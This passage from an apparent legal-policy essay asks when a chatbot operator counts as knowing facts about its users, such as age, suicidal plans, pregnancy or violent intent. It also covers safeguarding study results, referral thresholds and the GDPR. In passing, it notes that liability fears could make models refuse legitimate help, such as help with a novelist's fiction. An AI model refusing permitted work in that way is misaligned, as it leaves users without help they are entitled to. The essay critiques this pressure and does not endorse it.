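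Lior's own example is also hard to reconcile with the rule. Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide in October 2025, and his father's complaint says that Google had flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Lior suggests that so many flags, together with earlier cases of harm, could support a duty to protect him. But if nobody at Google had reviewed the flags, a rule that requires human review would impose no duty on the company. If the flags alone are enough, then the software's records trigger the duty.

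### The fact was in the log

A rule based on the log would be easy to apply because a court would only need to search the saved text. Operators couldn't avoid it by leaving messages unread. Mukherjee and Chang support a limited version of this idea when they use a system's risk scores as evidence against its developer.

The full version is as broad as a literal reading of Diamantis's theory, and it would also give operators a reason to keep fewer records. If an operator deleted every chat after an hour, its log would contain very little, and the eighth-grader would lose her best evidence.

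The other problem is that the important fact may have to be inferred from the words in the log. The woman's log includes her nausea and missed period, but not a pregnancy. The office worker's log includes a shooting, but not enough to tell whether he is planning one. The rule works well for facts that arrive in a standard form, such as an age bracket from a phone, and fairly well for plain statements like the man's.

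### The model represented and used it

In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, Chopra and White (2005) asked when an artificial agent knows something and when its principal can be said to know it too. They developed their answer in a later book, which Chopra summarises in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information* (2012). On their account, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true and the agent has ready access to it, can use it to do its job, and acquired it through a reliable process.

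They start from an ordinary exchange in which a passer-by asks whether you know the time, and you say yes while reaching for your phone. Similarly, we say that Amazon knows a customer's address because its software can find it quickly and send books there.

By this definition, the chatbot probably still knows the eighth-grader's school year at turn 60, as long as turn 3 is in the context, because the agent only has to be *able* to use the fact. If the rule required the model to have used the fact, a model that planned her fast as if for an adult wouldn't have "known" her age, and the operator would escape the duty because of the failure that harmed her. Chopra and White's wording avoids this. It is also easier to test, since asking a copy of the model how old the user is can show whether her age was available.

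Even if the model knew, the law would still have to attribute its knowledge to the operator. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise companies could reduce their liability by replacing writers, lawyers and doctors with software. Its examples concern what an agent does, not what it learns, but the reasoning also fits the homework service that replaced its tutor with a program.

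Proof is harder when the user never states the fact. The tools for reading activations make too many errors to decide most cases, and a business that rents its model usually can't run them. In the case of the office worker's story, the model can't know that he plans a shooting unless he does, because knowledge requires truth. Even if he does, the model may have represented the shooting only as part of a story.

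### A reasonable operator would have detected it

Mukherjee and Chang would judge an operator's precautions by a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. They would take P and L partly from the system's own predictions. Perrier likewise holds that companies ought to know more as searching gets cheaper. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) deals with a related excuse, that the path from an AI agent's action to the injury was too novel or obscure to foresee, and argues that accepting it would put responsibility in the wrong place.

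This rule removes most of the incentive for operators not to look, but it is hard to decide how much a reasonable operator would detect. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide some of the best evidence on this in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. They worked with three experienced mental health support workers on nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Each scenario used the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and contained five warning signs, none of them a crisis on its own. The user either gave all five in one message at turn 21 or mentioned them gradually. The support workers decided what a good reply would be, from gently suggesting support to pausing the task.

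| Models | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

If one company's model responds well to scattered signs in 87% of conversations, a competitor whose model does so in 5% can hardly claim that nothing better was possible. But the best model still fell short in 13% of these conversations, so a reasonable operator will miss some users too. The study measured replies, so we can't tell whether the weaker models missed the signs or noticed them and continued the task.

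Hindsight is another problem. Five remarks scattered over 21 turns look like an obvious pattern after a death, even though thousands of other users had made similar remarks when they were merely tired.

### The product behaved unsafely

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes rules that don't depend on an AI program's actual mental state. Current programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a law that requires intention could leave the harm they cause without a remedy. Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law either to presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or to hold the people behind it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. They say that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used a program in place of a human.

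Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires a guilty state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the speaker had some understanding that the statements were threatening. Without this requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of being prosecuted by mistake. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

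The program's *users* do have liberty, though, and an operator that fears liability may make its model refuse to discuss suicide or violence with anyone. On the rights of listeners, Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect a deliberate lie about a public figure just because people want to hear it. That is a good answer for defamation, but it is less convincing for the office worker if he really is writing a novel, since he would lose legitimate help and no falsehood is involved.

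Their copyright proposal could reduce this pressure. They suggest a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies that have taken specified steps, such as filtering what a model copies. A legislature could similarly protect an operator that regularly tests its model's replies to young or suicidal users and fixes the failures it finds.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reject the view that AI systems can't have intentions because they lack minds, citing Ayres and Balkin as an example. They argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, so legal intent is more than a report of someone's inner state, and courts could treat some AI conduct as intentional too. Both sides still place responsibility on the humans and companies behind the system. Gervais and Nay also regard missing age checks or crisis detection as product design defects, which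 is a version of the fifth rule.

A rule about behaviour can't support every duty, because an operator has to identify a child before it can alert a parent or delete the child's data.

### The four users under the five rules

The table shows whether the operator would owe the user some response under each rule.

| Rule | Eighth-grader | Suicidal plan | Possible pregnancy | Violent story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
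| A person was aware | No | No | No | No |
| The fact was in the log | Yes | Yes | No, only the cues | No, only the story |
| The model represented and used it | Only if her age affected the reply | Very probably | Possibly, but hard to prove | Unclear |
| A reasonable operator would have detected it | Probably | Yes | Debatable | Perhaps enough for a closer look |
| The product behaved unsafely | Yes, if it plans the fast | Yes, if it ignores or encourages the plan | Yes, if it gives a dose without a warning | Only if it helps with a real attack |

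The suicidal plan causes the least disagreement. Every rule except the first would probably require a response, and the first is an exception only because nobody has read the message yet. A law that left this man without help until an employee opened his chat would be very hard to defend.

For the eighth-grader, the result depends mostly on whether an unread statement counts as awareness. She stated her age, and it is true and relevant, so the case for a duty is strong. The remaining objections concern fairness to the operator and the burden of checking. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) reports that child safety experts criticized a similar failure, in which a 14-year-old asked a chatbot for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. One called the reply "totally dismissive" of the age gap. Both ages were in the conversation, so a rule based on the log would have covered this child too.

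The fifth rule handles the possible pregnancy better than the fourth. The fourth rule is based on detection, so it encourages the operator to work out whether this woman is pregnant. The fifth is based on behaviour, so the model can warn everyone who asks about isotretinoin and suggest a pregnancy test to anyone who could be pregnant, without having to infer anything about her.

The violent story is different because the rules differ on which fact is relevant. The log establishes that he wrote the story. But the duty to warn depends on what he will do, which nobody can establish even with full access to the model's activations and the company's files. Whether the operator should act on a sign as weak as the story depends on what acting would involve.

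### Do cheaper duties need less certainty?

An operator could respond to the office worker by having the model answer more carefully in the same conversation, having it offer help, having the software send the case to a human reviewer, or telling the police. Telling the police can do serious damage if he is only writing fiction.

Consider how often a flag for planned violence would be right. All the figures here are assumptions:

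- 1.2 billion people use the chatbot each week
- one in a million of them is planning violence, which makes 1,200 people
- a classifier flags 90% of those people
- it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else

The classifier would correctly flag 1,080 people and wrongly flag about 1.2 million, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. The real situation could be worse, because the calculation counts only one decision per user per week, and scoring every message would create many more chances for a false alarm. Even if engineers could cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold without missing more real cases, about 12,000 false alarms would remain.

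Human review helps, but perhaps not enough. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the real plans and mistake one false alarm in 100 for a plan. The police would then receive 864 justified reports and about 12,000 unjustified ones every week.

The Hand formula can show what each response requires. If a response prevents only a share e of the loss, it is worth its burden when

P > B / (e × L)

Let one unit be the annoyance of a needlessly cautious answer, and let the loss from an attack be 100,000 units. With invented burdens and effects, the thresholds are:

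| Response | Burden | Share of loss prevented | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer more carefully | 1 | 5% | 0.02% |
| Offer help | 2 | 5% | 0.04% |
| Send to a human reviewer | 15 | 20% | 0.075% |
| Tell the police | 5,000 | 30% | 17% |

A flag alone, at 0.09%, would justify the first three responses but not a call to the police. A case that passed human review would still have a probability of only about 7%, so the reviewers would need more specific evidence, such as a purchased weapon or a date, before calling them.

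So less burdensome responses generally need less certainty, but the threshold also depends on the size of the loss and how much of it the response prevents. If an attack did 100 times as much harm, the threshold for calling the police would fall to about 0.17%, and one could argue for reporting people on very weak evidence. Someone who finds that unacceptable probably thinks people have a right not to be reported on a guess, however large the possible loss. That disagreement is about rights, so better classifiers wouldn't resolve it.

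*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) sides with rights and sets conditions a company must meet before it goes to the police on its own initiative. The danger must be to life or physical safety, the judgement must rest on facts in the conversation, and a human must review the case. The company must publish in advance which facts decide a referral, and hand over only the information needed. The harm should normally be imminent and the target identifiable. An exception applies where the chat reveals concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, and a human has confirmed an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. The paper recommends referring people at risk of self-harm to crisis or emergency services instead of the police.

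Cheon and colleagues compared these conditions with 27 public documents from six American AI companies. Only OpenAI said that humans decide whether to refer a user. No company specified which facts lead to a referral or said that it tells the user afterwards.

The danger to users is real. In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She had named a target, so the referral may well have been justified. But Cheon and colleagues argue that preventing an attack and punishing someone for words written to a chatbot need separate justifications, and that a judge should review the case for punishment.

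Responses that take little effort can also do harm if they offer the wrong kind of help. The experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* objected to chatbots that gave advice before they understood the situation. One worried that telling a child to talk to their mother, who seemed at risk of an overdose, might put the child in more danger.

These differences suggest using a different rule for each kind of response. A duty to answer safely can depend on how the product behaves, and a duty to offer help can depend on what reasonable software would detect. A duty to tell the police should arise only after a person has read the conversation and found specific facts. Under these rules, the eighth-grader would be entitled to a safer answer at turn 60, even though nobody at the company knew she existed.

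### What each rule encourages

If the duty to tell the police begins only when a person reads the conversation, an operator can avoid it by employing few reviewers or by setting a very high threshold for flags. A legislature could respond by requiring human review of every flag above a fixed score. The operator might then choose a classifier that rarely gives high scores. Regulators could check for this by running scripted conversations through the system, much as Peart and colleagues did, and counting how many reach a reviewer.

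As another remedy, Gervais and Nay suggest that courts may infer a company was aware of a danger if it declined to test how its system behaves in a high-risk setting. This inference would discourage companies from avoiding safety tests. It helps less with the duty to warn, because a company can test its product thoroughly and still know nothing about the office worker.

A duty to detect, by contrast, encourages operators to look at everything. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that laws such as SB 243 may lead operators to keep chat logs and draw sensitive inferences about users, possibly in conflict with privacy law. Lior adds that an overly broad duty could encourage companies to watch their users and let governments collect what they find. In the United States, this might violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches and can cover private companies that search on the government's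 behalf.

Users may also say less if they think a chatbot could report them. Cheon and colleagues cite indirect evidence for this. Views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013. If people with suicidal thoughts reacted the same way, a reporting duty would reduce the number of disclosures it was meant to catch.

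Chopra and White argued in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* (2007) that privacy depends on what software can do, and is allowed to do, with the information. They therefore rejected the claim, often made by supporters of automated detection, that nobody's privacy suffers if no human reads the chats. On their view, a model that infers a pregnancy, warns the user about a drug and keeps no record intrudes much less than one that saves "pregnant" to a profile for advertisers. But without a record, the operator may later be unable to prove that the model warned the user.

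### When the inference itself is restricted

In the European Union, an operator may need a legal basis even to draw the inference. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing certain kinds of personal data, including data about health, sexual orientation and religion, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022, in case C-184/20, that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers facts that someone can only infer. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published declarations online. These could name a spouse or partner, which might let a reader deduce the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such a name counted as processing sensitive data. It acknowledged that the phrase "data concerning health" might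 suggest a more direct link than "data revealing" a person's religion, but it read all the categories broadly so as not to weaken the protection. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition doesn't depend on whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

Article 9 treats the four users differently. Age isn't on its list, so the article doesn't prevent an operator from working out that the eighth-grader is about 13, though other parts of the GDPR still apply. A suicidal plan and an inferred pregnancy are both very likely health data. A violent story isn't on the list, but a label such as "possibly psychotic" would be.

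Companies can object that almost any long conversation lets someone infer something about the user's health. If all such text is sensitive, an operator needs an exception for nearly every chat, and it can't sort the sensitive chats from the others without analysing them first. The United Kingdom's data regulator takes a narrower approach in its guidance, which depends on how certain the inference is and whether the company is drawing it deliberately. Defenders of the court's reading answer that companies now learn most sensitive facts by inference. If Article 9 covered only what people state outright, it would not protect a woman who chose not to mention her pregnancy when a company inferred it.

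They can also point out that the exceptions allow some processing for safety. Article 9 allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides for it with suitable safeguards. The exception for saving someone's life applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a suicidal adult typing to a chatbot may well be capable. A European legislature that wanted operators to detect suicidal plans should therefore authorise the detection in the law that requires it, and say how long operators may keep the result.
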